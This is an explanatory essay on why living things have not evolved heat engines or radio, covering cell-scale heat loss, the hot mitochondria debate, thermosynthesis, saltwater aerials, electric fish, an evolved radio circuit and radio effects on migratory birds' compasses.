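Evolution began with single cells, which are too small to keep anything hot for long. The time heat takes to cross a distance L of water is roughly L²/α, where α is water's thermal diffusivity. *The challenge of intracellular temperature* (Suzuki and Plakhotnik, 2020) gives α as 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ square metres per second, so heat crosses a micrometre in about 7 microseconds, a millimetre in about 7 seconds and 10 centimetres in about 19 hours. A heat engine a micrometre wide would have to finish each stroke within a few microseconds, before its hot and cold ends reached the same temperature.

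A cell could instead keep replacing the heat it lost, but this would take far more power than it has. Keeping a ball of radius R warmer than the surrounding water by ΔT takes a power of 4πκRΔT, where κ is water's thermal conductivity, about 0.6 watts per metre per kelvin. A cell 10 micrometres across would need 38 microwatts to stay one degree warmer. Leighton and Machta (2026), in *Nonequilibrium fluctuations could explain the hot mitochondria paradox*, put the energy budget of a typical cell at about 100 picowatts, which is nearly 400,000 times too little. By the same formula, the cell's own heat warms it by about three millionths of a degree.

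Some cells produce more heat. Treberg and Mailloux (2026), in *Re‐Evaluating Hot Mitochondria*, estimate that a guinea pig's heart muscle cell can give off 1,390 picowatts. But the cell is also larger, and this heat would still warm it by only about a hundred-thousandth of a degree.

Animals get warm because they pack many cells together. According to *Heatomics* (2026), the temperature rise grows as the two-thirds power of the tissue's volume, so doubling the width of a lump of tissue quadruples its temperature rise above its surroundings. A large animal can therefore keep a useful temperature difference between its core and the air, while a bacterium can't keep one at all.

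### The dispute over hot mitochondria

Some biologists have measured temperature differences inside cells that seem impossible by this arithmetic. The best-known claim is from 2018, when Chrétien and colleagues used a fluorescent dye that dims as it warms and reported that mitochondria in human cells run at close to 50 °C. *Decoding Cellular Temperature via Neural Network-Aided Fluorescent Thermometry* (2025) reports a smaller difference, with mitochondria averaging 39.0 °C and the surrounding cell fluid 37.6 °C.

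Baffou, Rigneault and colleagues (2014) argued in *A critique of methods for temperature imaging in single cells* that a single cell can't substantially raise its own temperature. Researchers now call the mismatch between measurement and calculation the "10⁵ gap", because the measured temperature differences are around 100,000 times larger than the calculated ones.

Defenders of the measurements reply that the calculations treat the cell as plain water. Suzuki and Plakhotnik cite an experiment in which a single lipid membrane, like those around a mitochondrion, conducted heat about a third as well as water. But a threefold difference does very little to close a 100,000-fold gap. Tkachenko, Yoval-Sánchez and Galkin (2026), in *Hot Mitochondria and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, considered whether the membrane could pump heat inwards. Even a perfect pump using all the mitochondrion's power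 would keep the inside at most 0.005 °C warmer.

The dye results also have internal problems. In the 2018 experiment, the cells eventually used up all their oxygen, which should have stopped most of their heat production. Treberg and Mailloux point out that the dye then took about half an hour to register a cooling of 10 °C, even though it responds within seconds when the surrounding liquid changes temperature. The 2025 measurements include a spot at 35.7 °C in a cell kept at 37 °C. Heat production cannot make part of a cell colder than its surroundings, so at least some of the variation is probably measurement error.

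One result is harder to dismiss because it came from a tiny electrical thermometer instead of a dye. Suzuki and Plakhotnik describe an experiment on sea slug nerve cells in which researchers added a chemical that makes mitochondria burn fuel without producing ATP, and the temperature near the mitochondria rose by about 7.5 °C. The fast part of the rise kept pace with the flow of protons through the mitochondrial membranes. That could mean the protons released the heat, but Kruglov, Romshin and colleagues (2023), in *Warm Cells, Hot Mitochondria*, warn that such thermometers can also respond to acidity and local electric fields, and moving protons would change both.

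Leighton and Machta propose that the probes work properly but are not measuring ordinary temperature. Molecular machines inside a mitochondrion constantly jostle their surroundings, and a probe that registers this jostling as well as the random motion of heat will read too high. In their model, less power than a single ATP-making enzyme puts out could produce a false reading of 10 °C. If they are right, probes that respond slowly should read hotter than fast ones, which would be fairly easy to test.

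Even if mitochondria do run at 50 °C in a cell at 37 °C, a heat engine would be of little use to the cell. The Carnot limit for that temperature difference is 4%, and mitochondria already capture far more of their fuel's energy than that by making ATP.

### Small engines, and a beetle

Heat loss makes engines hard to shrink. A methane flame goes out in a gap narrower than about two millimetres, because the walls absorb heat faster than the burning gas releases it. The smallest mass-produced model aircraft engines had cylinders about six millimetres wide, and engines of roughly that size turn only a few per cent of their fuel's energy into work.

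Physicists have built much smaller heat engines by doing without fuel. In 2011 Valentin Blickle and Clemens Bechinger, in Stuttgart, made one from a single plastic bead about three micrometres wide, held in water by a laser beam. A second laser heated the water by tens of degrees, the researchers loosened and tightened the beam in time with the heating, and the bead did a tiny amount of work on each cycle. A cell-sized heat engine is therefore physically possible, provided that an external source supplies the heat and uses vastly more power than the engine produces.

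Bombardier beetles come closer than any other animal to having a heat engine. The beetle keeps hydrogen peroxide and chemicals called hydroquinones in a reservoir in its abdomen. When an ant attacks, the beetle squeezes some of the mixture into a tough-walled chamber, where enzymes set off a violent reaction. The liquid heats to about 100 °C, some of it boils, and the pressure of steam and oxygen drives the rest out at around 10 metres per second. The pressure also pinches the inlet shut. When the pressure falls, more liquid enters, and some species repeat this cycle about 500 times a second.

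In a bombardier beetle's spray, heat makes a gas expand and push matter out of a nozzle, so the beetle has, in a loose sense, a heat engine, specifically a jet engine. It is extremely inefficient. The reaction gives off about 800 joules per gram of spray, while a gram moving at 10 metres per second carries 0.05 joules, so less than a ten-thousandth of the heat becomes motion. This inefficiency doesn't matter because the beetle benefits from burning the ant, not from thrust. But the beetle shows that animals can evolve a valve and a chamber that survive boiling liquid. Small size is no obstacle either, because each pulse lasts about two milliseconds and heat takes far longer than that to cross a chamber a few tenths of a millimetre wide.

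### Thermosynthesis

The biochemist Anthonie Muller has argued since the 1980s that the earliest life ran on heat engines, which cells later abandoned. Muller calls this way of getting energy thermosynthesis. It avoids the problem of heat leaking across the cell because it doesn't require a temperature difference inside it. Instead, the whole cell drifts in a convection current, such as one in a volcanic hot spring, and warms and cools with the water. Small size helps because it lets the cell reach the temperature of the water almost at once.

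Muller and Schulze-Makuch (2006), in *Thermal Energy and the Origin of Life*, base the mechanism on ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of the ATP in living things today. ATP forms from two smaller molecules, ADP and phosphate. Joining them takes energy in water, but not inside a dry cleft in the enzyme. The enzyme then binds the ATP tightly, so releasing it takes energy, which modern cells get from protons flowing through a membrane.

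The proposed ancestor, a single protein named pF1, would have used heat instead. In cool water it would fold, bind ADP and phosphate, and form ATP. In hot water it would unfold and release the ATP, then fold again as it cooled. Measurements on the modern enzyme give a rough estimate of the energy gained per cycle. Unfolding absorbs 660 kilojoules per mole at about 330 K, and binding ATP or ADP raises the unfolding temperature by about 7.5 degrees, so the maximum gain is 660 × 7.5/330, or 15 kilojoules per mole.

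Muller and Schulze-Makuch consider that enough energy for the bonds that link the units of proteins and genes, but it looks low for ATP. Muller's 2009 paper says that making ATP takes 30 kilojoules per mole under standard conditions and up to 50 in living cells. They suggest that an early protein may have had more favourable properties than the modern enzyme, but nobody can know. pF1 would also have made ATP very slowly, producing one molecule for each trip around the hot spring, whereas a modern ATP synthase makes around a hundred a second.

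Muller has also proposed less convincing engines that work on a steady temperature difference. One is a protein filament attached to a hot vent on the sea floor. It would stretch out into cold water, change shape there, pull back to the vent, warm up and stretch out again. If the water cooled by 300 °C over one millimetre, a filament one micrometre long would span a difference of only 0.3 °C, probably too little to fold and unfold a protein. Muller and Schulze-Makuch concede that a constant gradient may be inadequate over microscopic distances, and rely on turbulence to make the temperature fluctuate.

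They also imagine a microbe that warms a water-filled compartment near a vent and then swims away to use the heat. They calculate that a compartment with a tenth of a bacterium's mass could yield 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules as it cooled by one degree. That is enough to make fewer than 20,000 molecules of ATP, whereas a bacterium needs something like ten billion to copy itself. By the L²/α rule, a compartment that small would also cool in less than a microsecond. The scheme is more plausible for a giant cell. Some tropical algae have a compartment holding 10 grams of water, which would stay warm for about 20 minutes.

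Muller and Schulze-Makuch acknowledge that nobody has observed an organism living on heat. They offer four possible explanations: living on heat may be impossible for some unknown reason, light may have been a better energy source from the start, such organisms may exist undiscovered, or they may have been outcompeted by organisms that used light and chemicals. They favour the last, citing the workings of ATP synthase and the role that temperature cycles still play in the germination and cell division of many organisms. A short sequence found in ATP synthase also appears in 10–18% of the predicted proteins of sequenced genomes. This would be expected if a protein like pF1 had evolved very early, but also if an early ATP-handling protein had never used heat.

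The chemistry has some experimental support. Muller and Schulze-Makuch, in *Sorption heat engines*, cite work by Matsuno and colleagues, who made short protein chains by suddenly cooling a solution from 200–250 °C to 0 °C. This shows that a temperature drop can leave energy-rich bonds behind, though no protein could survive the starting temperatures. In a computer model from *Periodic Temperature Fluctuations as an Energy Source for RNA Evolution*, a smaller swing of 32 °C, for which the Carnot limit is 10.2%, drives the build-up of RNA. A working pF1 is still missing. Making one in the laboratory would turn thermosynthesis from an ingenious idea into a serious possibility, though it wouldn't establish that early life used it.

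If Muller is right, evolution did produce heat engines and then replaced them with something better, much as some engineers hope to replace petrol engines with fuel cells.

### Sunlight as the hot side

There is also an argument that life is already full of heat engines. Gelbwaser-Klimovsky and Aspuru-Guzik (2016), in *On thermodynamic inconsistencies in several photosynthetic and solar cell models*, describe plants and solar cells as "effectively heat engines" because they turn heat from the Sun into useful energy. The paper's preprint gives a Carnot limit of 95%, with the Sun's surface at about 6,000 K as the hot side and the leaf at about 300 K as the cold side. *O2 and Other High-Energy Molecules in Photosynthesis* argues that sunlight is radiant heat and that textbooks are therefore wrong to say that cells can't use heat as an energy source.

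Specialists have argued for decades about whether the Carnot limit applies to photosynthesis. *Thermodynamics of primary photosynthesis* (Mauzerall, 2013) reviews the dispute. Lavergne and Joliot treated chlorophyll that has just absorbed light as if it were at about 1,100 K, and calculated a maximum efficiency of around 70%. Parson argued that the Carnot cycle doesn't apply and that reaction speeds determine the efficiency. *Photosynthesis and negative entropy production* also rejects the Carnot formula for single light-absorbing units, arguing that they lose very little entropy when they capture light. It concludes that photosynthesis could violate the second law of thermodynamics, which Mauzerall and several others think is a mistake.

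In practice, leaves stay far below any of these limits. *What limits photosynthesis?* (2020) gives a theoretical maximum of 36% for converting light into chemical energy, which plants approach in dim light, but reports that real ecosystems convert less than 3%.

Calling photosynthesis a heat engine seems fair as physics, and it helps to explain what organisms lack. A leaf uses the temperature difference of thousands of degrees between itself and the Sun, 150 million kilometres away. Each photon of red light gives a few electrons about 70 times the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature, and chlorophyll passes that energy on before it can spread out as heat, so no part of the leaf has to get hot. *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* explains that sunlight loses most of its capacity to do work once it has warmed the ground, because the ground is so much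 colder than the Sun. This helps to explain why an organism with access to light would have little use for lukewarm water as a source of energy.

### From Newcomen to the power station

Human engineers built machines that burn fuel to keep one part very hot and get work from the temperature difference, which no organism does. For a long time these machines were inefficient. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and air pressure pushed the piston down. With steam at 100 °C and water at 20 °C, the Carnot limit on its efficiency was 21%. The engine's actual efficiency was far lower, mainly because each jet of water chilled the cylinder and the next charge of steam had to reheat it. James Watt's main improvement, patented in 1769, was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

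| Engine | Period | Fuel energy turned into work (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine | 1712 | 0.5% |
| John Smeaton's improved version | 1770s | 1% |
| Watt's engine | 1780s | 3% |
| Best Cornish pumping engines | 1830s–40s | 10% |
| Rudolf Diesel's engine | 1897 | 26% |
| Modern coal power plant | today | 40–47% |
| Gas turbine with steam turbine | today | just over 60% |

Most of the later gains in efficiency came from hotter gas. The best gas turbines burn fuel at around 1,600 °C, which gives a Carnot limit of 84%. Their blades survive only because they are made of special alloys and have cooling air blown through them.

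Engineers took 185 years, from Newcomen to Diesel, to match the efficiency of muscle, but less efficient engines were still worth having. Newcomen's engines often stood at coal mines and burned coal too poor to sell, whereas horses needed hay. An animal with a heat engine in its body would have had to fuel it with the same food that fed its muscles. If that engine were as inefficient as Newcomen's, the animal would need about 50 times as much food to do the same work as it would using muscle.

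### Would an engine help an elephant?

A large animal would at least be big enough to keep a boiler hot. By the formula used earlier for cells, a boiler 20 centimetres across, kept at 140 °C inside an elephant, would lose about 80 watts to the surrounding tissue, plus whatever the blood carried away. An elephant gives off around 2,000 watts at rest, so it could probably make up the loss. The boiler would need a mineral lining, which many animals could make, although a brittle one might crack under pressure.

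The Carnot limit for the elephant's boiler is 25%, and a real engine would fall well short of it, so muscle would still be more efficient. An engine that ran on waste body heat would need no extra fuel, so its low efficiency would matter less, as Muller notes. But for a person giving off 100 watts, the 5.5% limit allows at most 5.5 watts. Most of the temperature drop also lies in the air just outside the skin, where an internal organ couldn't use it. In 1998 Seiko sold a wristwatch that ran on the difference between skin and air temperature, but a watch needs only about a millionth of a watt.

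A fully developed engine could conceivably benefit an animal that found enough fuel for it. A car engine delivers roughly a kilowatt per kilogram, several times what muscle can sustain, and the best power plants are more than twice as efficient as muscle. But every early version of such an engine would have been heavier and used more fuel than the muscle it replaced, so a lineage evolving one would have had to cross a fitness valley. Muscle could improve in small steps from proteins that cells already used to move their contents.

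An engine might also have let animals use fuels they can't digest, such as wood. Termites get energy from wood without an engine, because microbes in their guts break it down at body temperature and release compounds that the termites absorb.

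## Radio

A radio transmitter works at body temperature, and the smallest ones are no bigger than a grain of rice. Radio therefore needs neither the heat of a furnace nor the size of a steam engine. Yet people have communicated by radio for over 100 years and nobody has ever observed another organism doing so, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Can Organisms Sense via Radio Frequency?*

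### What a radio link needs

Radio waves have frequencies of about 3 kilohertz to 300 gigahertz (3,000 to 300 billion cycles a second), far lower than those of light. An electric charge emits them when it accelerates. A transmitter therefore needs an oscillator, which drives current back and forth at the frequency of the wave, and an aerial, a conductor that carries the current.

The wave drives a much weaker current in the receiver's aerial. A tuned circuit responds strongly to one frequency, as a swing responds to pushes at the right rate, and so separates the signal from background noise. The receiver then has to turn this fast oscillation into something slower, such as a sound or, in an animal, a nerve impulse.

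The first animal with a radio transmitter would also gain nothing from calling if no other animal could receive the signal, much as the first animal able to learn from others gains nothing if its companions know nothing worth copying.

### Why eyes can't see radio

An eye detects light when a photon, the smallest packet of light, changes the shape of a pigment molecule. A photon's energy is E = hf, where h is Planck's constant and f is the frequency, so radio photons have very little:

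- photon of green light: 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules
- typical thermal energy of a molecule at 37 °C (kT): 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules
- radio photon at 1 gigahertz: 6.6 × 10⁻²⁵ joules

The radio photon carries about 6,500 times less energy than thermal motion, while the green photon carries about 85 times more. If a single radio photon could switch a pigment molecule, body heat would switch it constantly. Cobb (2013) similarly argues in *Why don't any organisms detect radio waves?* that radio photons have too little energy to move electrons between energy states.

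This argument rules out an eye that sees radio waves, but not a radio receiver, because receivers don't detect photons one at a time. A one-milliwatt transmitter emits more than 10²¹ photons a second at 1 gigahertz, and together they push the charges in an aerial back and forth in step.

Very strong radio waves can also heat the body. People near a powerful radar sometimes hear its pulses as clicks, because each pulse warms the head very slightly and the sudden expansion sends a pressure wave to the inner ear. Lin, a bioengineer, describes military simulations of this effect in which the most intense pulses produced pressures high enough to injure the brain. No natural source on Earth emits microwave pulses nearly that strong.

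### An aerial made of salt water

Animals have no copper wire, but their salty body fluids conduct electricity. How much worse would a saltwater aerial be than a copper one?

Engineers describe how well an aerial radiates by its radiation resistance. The higher this is, the more power the aerial gives off for a given current. For a straight aerial of length L, fed in the middle and much shorter than the wavelength λ (a short dipole), it is:

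R = 20π²(L/λ)²

At 30 megahertz the wavelength is 10 metres, so a one-metre aerial has a radiation resistance of 20π² × 0.01, or about 2 ohms. The aerial's ordinary electrical resistance turns the rest of the power into heat. A rod of body fluid one metre long and one centimetre in radius, with a conductivity of about 1 siemens per metre, has a resistance of about 3,200 ohms. The current in a short dipole falls to zero at the tips, which cuts the effective resistance to a third, or about 1,000 ohms. The rod therefore radiates 2/(2 + 1,000) of the power, or 0.2%.

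The current in copper flows in a thin layer at the surface, but the loss resistance is still less than a hundredth of an ohm. The table compares the two materials at 30 megahertz and 1 kilohertz, near the highest rate at which electric fish discharge.

| Aerial | Radiation resistance (ohms) | Effective loss (ohms) | Share of power radiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 30 MHz | 2 | 0.008 | 99.6% |
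| Salt water, 30 MHz | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Copper, 1 kHz | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.005% |
| Salt water, 1 kHz | 0.000000002 | 1,000 | 2 parts in a trillion |

Replacing copper with salt water at 30 megahertz makes the aerial about 500 times less efficient. Lowering the salt-water aerial's frequency to 1 kilohertz makes it about 900 million times less efficient. Even a copper aerial at 1 kilohertz is about 40 times less efficient than a salt-water one at 30 megahertz. An animal might be able to grow copper wires, since cells could easily reduce copper, but it would still barely radiate at the frequency of an electric fish's discharges.

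An efficiency of 0.2% is poor but might be enough. An animal that put one watt into the aerial would radiate two milliwatts, about as much as a wireless earphone. A thicker body has lower resistance, so increasing the radius from one centimetre to five would raise the efficiency to between 4 and 5%.

The lack of a fast oscillator is therefore a bigger obstacle than the lack of metal. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, because ions have to flow through channels in the cell membrane and the channels take time to open and close. In that time, a 30-megahertz wave goes through 30,000 cycles. Molecules can oscillate much faster. *Radiofrequency disorientation in migratory birds* (Hore, 2026) describes a protein in birds' eyes in which pairs of electrons oscillate at up to about 100 megahertz. But a transmitter needs an enormous number of charges moving in step, and these pairs start oscillating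 at different times, so their tiny fields mostly cancel out.

Sparks offer a crude way around this problem because their current changes very fast, and the first human transmitters used them. An electric eel can produce as much as 860 volts, enough for a spark across slightly less than a tenth of a millimetre of dry air, but it lives in water, where the current flows away without sparking. Mammals with dry fur give off small sparks by accident, and a radio held close to one can pick up the crackle. It would therefore be too strong to say that living things are fundamentally unable to transmit radio.

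Water hinders radio waves as well as sparks. At 30 megahertz, the strength of a radio wave in seawater falls by nearly two thirds every five centimetres. At 1 kilohertz, the same drop takes about eight metres. Life was largely confined to water for most of its history, so evolution has had much less time to produce useful radio than the age of life suggests.

### Half a radio

The best-known explanation for why evolution never produced radio comes from the science journalist Michael Le Page, who published it in New Scientist in April 2008. It was part of a series on 24 myths and misconceptions about evolution, including the idea that evolution is limitlessly creative (listed by PvM 2008 on the blog The Panda's Thumb).

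Le Page argued that two-way radio could be useful to many animals, for example to give silent alarm calls or to find other members of their species. But a receiver or a transmitter might be useless without the other. An animal would learn nothing useful from natural radio waves, such as those from lightning, so selection would not favour a receiver, and without receivers there would be no benefit in transmitting. Radio would then face a fitness valley like that of the proto-wheel.

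Le Page cited nanoscale receivers as evidence that radio is physically possible for an organism. This evidence is weak because the best-known receiver, a single carbon nanotube from 2007 that vibrated in time with the radio wave, worked in a vacuum and needed a high voltage. In a cell, the surrounding water would quickly damp the vibration.

The rest of the argument is that no natural radio signals are worth receiving and that a transmitter can't evolve before there are receivers. Both claims are too strong as stated.

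### Is lightning worth hearing?

Cobb also doubts that there is much natural radio to detect, citing a calculation by the astronomer Tim O'Brien that the Lovell telescope collects about 10⁻⁵ joules a year from Cygnus A, one of the brightest radio sources in the sky. That is roughly the energy of five snowflakes hitting the ground. But Cygnus A is 800 million light years away. A typical lightning stroke 100 kilometres away produces a brief electric field of around 5 volts per metre, thousands of times stronger than a kitchen radio needs to pick up a station.

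Nerves can even detect radio waves if they are connected to an aerial. In the 1780s the Italian anatomist Luigi Galvani attached frogs' legs to a long wire outdoors. When lightning flashed, the wire acted as an aerial and the legs twitched.

Hore suggests that a radio sense might warn migrating birds of bad weather and magnetic storms. These storms, caused by eruptions on the Sun, make the Earth's magnetic field less reliable for navigation.

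However, animals may be able to get much of this information in other ways. Kelley and Garstang (2013) calculated in *On the Possible Detection of Lightning Storms by Elephants* that elephants should be able to hear thunderstorms at least 100 kilometres away. It is doubtful that they act on what they hear, since *Local rainfall is more likely than distant thunderstorms to affect movement behaviour*, a study of elephants in northern Kenya, concludes that nearby rain matters more. If an animal that can already hear distant storms pays them little attention, detecting them by radio would probably bring it little benefit.

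Lightning does give animals useful information, contrary to Le Page, but the fitness benefit of detecting it by radio could still be too small for selection to maintain a detector. A primitive receiver would also have to compete with ears and eyes that had been improving for hundreds of millions of years.

### How other signals got started

Senders and receivers don't have to evolve at the same time. In *Why has evolution failed to utilise radio transmission & reception?*, an online discussion among physics enthusiasts, one contributor points out that ears were useful for hearing footsteps and falling trees before any animal had a voice. Calls could then evolve because other animals could already hear them.

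A signal can also begin as a by-product. *Information tinkering in an animal communication system* suggests that woodpeckers' drumming grew out of pecking for food and came to carry more information. The pecking was already audible, so the signal didn't need to evolve from nothing.

Bioluminescence, the production of light by living things, is physically the closest counterpart to radio, because light is also an electromagnetic wave. Fireflies flash to find mates, and many deep-sea animals use light to signal or to lure prey. Bioluminescence has evolved dozens of times. Animals already had eyes for sunlight, so other animals could see even a faint glow. Light is also much easier for a cell to make than radio waves, because a chemical reaction can leave a molecule with extra energy, which the molecule releases as a photon. This requires no oscillator or long aerial.

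Electric fish signal in a way that comes closer to radio. The African mormyrids, a family of more than 200 species, have an electric organ near the base of the tail, made of stacked disc-shaped cells. The cells fire together, so their small voltages add up like those of batteries in series. The pulse is typically a few volts and lasts about a millisecond, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Jump in communication skills led to species explosion among electric fishes* (2011).

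The shape of the pulse differs with a fish's species, sex and rank, and between individuals. Sensors on one side of another fish's body respond to the start of the pulse and those on the other side to its end, and the brain compares the timing. The biologist Bruce Carlson tested whether fish notice small differences in shape by playing the same pulse until they stopped reacting, then playing a slightly altered version. Fish with the more complex type of brain reacted again. The lineage with this brain and the other necessary traits has split into new species three to five times faster than the other mormyrids.

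Electric communication needs both a sender and a receiver, and the ancestors of electric fish had a starting point for each. Muscles and nerves give off weak electric fields whenever they work, so an electric sense was already useful for detecting things such as hidden prey. The organs that send electric signals evolved mostly from muscle.

An electric fish's signal isn't radio, because its field stays around the fish like the field of a battery in water and doesn't travel away as a wave. The field also weakens quickly, falling to about an eighth when the distance doubles, so it is only useful at close range. One advantage, Carlson points out, is that the pulse keeps its shape as it weakens, whereas waves get distorted on the way.

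A fish probably couldn't turn this into radio by discharging faster and faster. By the aerial formula, doubling the frequency quadruples the share of power that a short salt-water aerial radiates, but doubling it from 1 kilohertz only raises that share from 2 parts in a trillion to 8. To radiate even a millionth of its power, the fish would have to reach about 700 kilohertz. That would take nine or ten doublings, each of which would probably use more energy without any benefit in radio range. This problem is more specific than the general claim that half a radio is useless. Electric communication began with by-product signals, which are far too low in frequency to radiate much.

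### A radio that evolved in a laboratory

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a 2002 paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, describes an experiment in which a partial radio did bring a benefit. The experiment used ten transistors plugged into a board of electronic switches, which a computer could change to rewire the circuit in less than a millisecond. The computer tested many random wirings, kept and recombined the best, and repeated the process over many generations.

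The target was an oscillator running at 25 kilohertz. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but Layzell provided none. The computer took 20 readings of each circuit's output over two milliseconds and gave points for a large signal, a frequency close to the target and a steady frequency.

Layzell had first rewarded only genuine oscillation, which transistors produce only under quite precise conditions. Random wirings almost never met those conditions, so there was nothing to select. The final scoring therefore gave points for a large output, even if it was just noise. With this change, 10 of the 20 runs produced a true oscillator within 1% of the target.

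Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly changing frequency. They appeared to be amplifying nearby computers' radio waves, which stayed steady enough over the two milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial, and an open switch kept the signal from draining away. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose and stayed up when someone held a hand close.

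The evolved circuits also depended on other accidental features of the laboratory. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged. Earlier circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through it. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain how even the successful oscillators worked, a problem that Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes as common with evolved designs. When they replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%.

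The experiment is good evidence that rewards affect whether radio evolves. Receivers evolved without any transmitter evolving alongside them, because the room was already full of steady signals and the scoring rewarded amplifiers along the way. Le Page's argument therefore depends on the surroundings, since half a radio could be very useful in a world with a constant, informative radio source.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about materials, because the circuits started with factory-made transistors, which can amplify a faint signal at high speed, and copper to carry it. The evolved radios also only received signals, and they didn't have to extract any information from them. A receiver would improve a bird's fitness only if the bird could get useful information from the signal.

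Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that built its own sensors in a comparable way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron sulphate solution, which made threads of metallic iron grow between the electrodes. By increasing the current whenever the threads responded as he wanted, Pask trained the dish in about half a day to tell a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. Vibration affected how the threads grew, although sound was not one of the device's intended inputs.

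### Birds that radio can confuse

Migratory birds give the strongest evidence that any animal responds to weak radio waves. They use the Earth's magnetic field as a compass, and in 2004 researchers found that radio waves stopped captive European robins from using it. Hore reports that three research groups have since found the effect in four species of songbird. Radio waves can disrupt the compass even when their magnetic field is as weak as 1 nanotesla, tens of thousands of times weaker than the Earth's.

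Radio noise from ordinary electrical equipment can disorient migratory birds. Robins in wooden huts at the University of Oldenburg, in Germany, could not find their migratory direction until researchers lined the huts with earthed aluminium sheets, which cut the noise about a hundredfold. When the researchers disconnected the earthing, the birds became disoriented again.

The leading explanation for how birds sense the Earth's magnetic field involves cryptochrome, a protein in the eye. Blue light moves an electron within the protein and leaves two unpaired electrons, known as a radical pair. The pair switches rapidly between two states, and the Earth's field affects how long it spends in each. This changes how much of a signalling molecule the protein produces, and the bird could use that amount to sense which way it is facing. Radio waves at the right frequencies should disturb the switching.

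The theory predicts an upper limit of about 116 megahertz on the radio noise that can disrupt a bird's magnetic compass. Leberecht, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested this on Eurasian blackcaps in *Upper bound for broadband radiofrequency field disruption of magnetic compass orientation*. Noise at 75–85 megahertz had disoriented blackcaps in an earlier experiment, but noise at 140–150 and 235–245 megahertz had no detectable effect. The groups were small, with 11 to 22 birds in each, and in one autumn test the birds exposed to noise were significantly oriented while those without it were not. Still, a limit between 80 and 145 megahertz fits the prediction well.

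The waves are far too weak to fit the radical-pair explanation. For a magnetic field to affect a radical pair, its strength in microteslas multiplied by the time the pair stays in rhythm, in microseconds, has to be at least about 20. With a 100-nanotesla field, the pair would have to stay in rhythm for about 200 microseconds, but it probably does so for only about one. Hore calculates that a 100-nanotesla field should change the compass signal about 5,000 times less than the Earth's field does, and a 1-nanotesla field about 50 million times less.

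Birds may have a separate radio sense. A changing magnetic field produces a voltage in a loop of conducting fluid, and the inner ear contains three such loops. Researchers have traced a pathway for magnetic information from the pigeon's inner ear to its brain, according to LMU's *An electric discovery* (2025). Kattnig (2026), in *Signals too small to sense*, argues that the voltages are too weak to provide a useful compass. But the voltage rises with the speed at which the field changes, and a 1-nanotesla radio field at 5 megahertz changes about 100 times faster than the Earth's field does for a bird turning its head once a second. Hore reports that Kattnig thinks this could explain how radio disrupts the compass, but the 116-megahertz limit is then harder to explain.

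Hore proposes replacing some atoms in cryptochrome with different isotopes, which would shift the radio frequencies that disturb it. If the frequencies that confuse the birds also shifted, the radio waves would be acting on cryptochrome. Otherwise, the birds would probably have a separate radio detector, which would mean evolution had already produced the receiving half of a radio.

There is no good evidence that birds use radio waves for anything, although the waves can affect their magnetic compass. *Effects of low-level RF fields reveal complex pattern of magnetic input* (Muheim and Phillips, 2023) reports that the waves don't simply block the compass. Zebra finches trained in a maze without radio waves became disoriented when the researchers switched on a field of about 10 nanoteslas, while finches trained in that field could find their way in it. The waves apparently change what a bird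 senses, and in principle a bird could learn what the change means.

Even so, the receiver would be very insensitive. The salt-water aerial described earlier, transmitting one watt at 30 megahertz, would produce a field of 1 nanotesla only within a metre or two. A chirp carries much further and uses less energy.

Radio noise can affect bats as well as birds. Bats exposed to weak noise between 10 kilohertz and 300 megahertz had trouble orienting for several hours afterwards, according to Microwave News' *Two Remarkable New Findings on Magnetic Navigation* (2026). Such a lasting effect is hard to explain by direct action on radical pairs, which exist for only microseconds. The noise may instead disturb how the brain processes the compass's signals or calibrates it.

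### Do cells use radio?

Some researchers suspect that biologists have missed radio signals between cells. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called RadioBio to find out whether cells communicate by electromagnetic waves. One grant of $3.3 million went to a team at Scripps led by Dimitri Deheyn, who thought that the light-producing cells of brittle stars, relatives of starfish, might have tiny aerials. These cells have hair-like cilia although they sit deep in tissue, where cilia have no obvious use. The team planned to expose brittle stars to radio waves and see whether they lit up.

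An aerial radiates poorly if it is much shorter than the wavelength, whether because the aerial is small or because the frequency is low. At 1 gigahertz, a cell ten micrometres long has a radiation resistance of about 0.0000002 ohms, ten million times less than the one-metre aerial at 30 megahertz. A cell would need a very strong signal or a very close neighbour to compensate.

The most striking positive result came in 2022, when engineers reported radio waves at around 3.18 and 3.45 gigahertz from films of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The signal varied much less after they killed the bacteria. Lin is sceptical because the detector may have picked up stray signals from mobile phone networks, which use the same frequency range. The engineers found nothing at 6.3 gigahertz, where there is less phone traffic.

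To show that cells communicate by radio, researchers would have to detect radio waves from one cell and find a second cell that responds to them and benefits from doing so. Detecting the waves alone wouldn't be enough, because all warm matter, including rocks and dead bacteria, gives off faint radio noise. DARPA has since ended the programme, and biologists still know of no organism that sends messages by radio.

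### From Maxwell to Marconi

People had a theory of radio waves before they had a useful signal. In 1865 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell published equations which implied that electric and magnetic fields could travel together as a wave. He calculated the wave's speed from electrical measurements, and it matched the speed of light. This suggested that light was such a wave and that others with much longer wavelengths should exist.

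Heinrich Hertz set out to test this theory two decades later. He made sparks jump between two metal conductors, which set current oscillating in them at tens of millions of cycles a second. When the resulting waves reached a loop of wire across the room, fainter sparks appeared in a tiny gap in the loop. The theory had given Hertz a reason to build both a transmitter and a receiver, even though no receiver yet existed and there were no natural signals for one to pick up.

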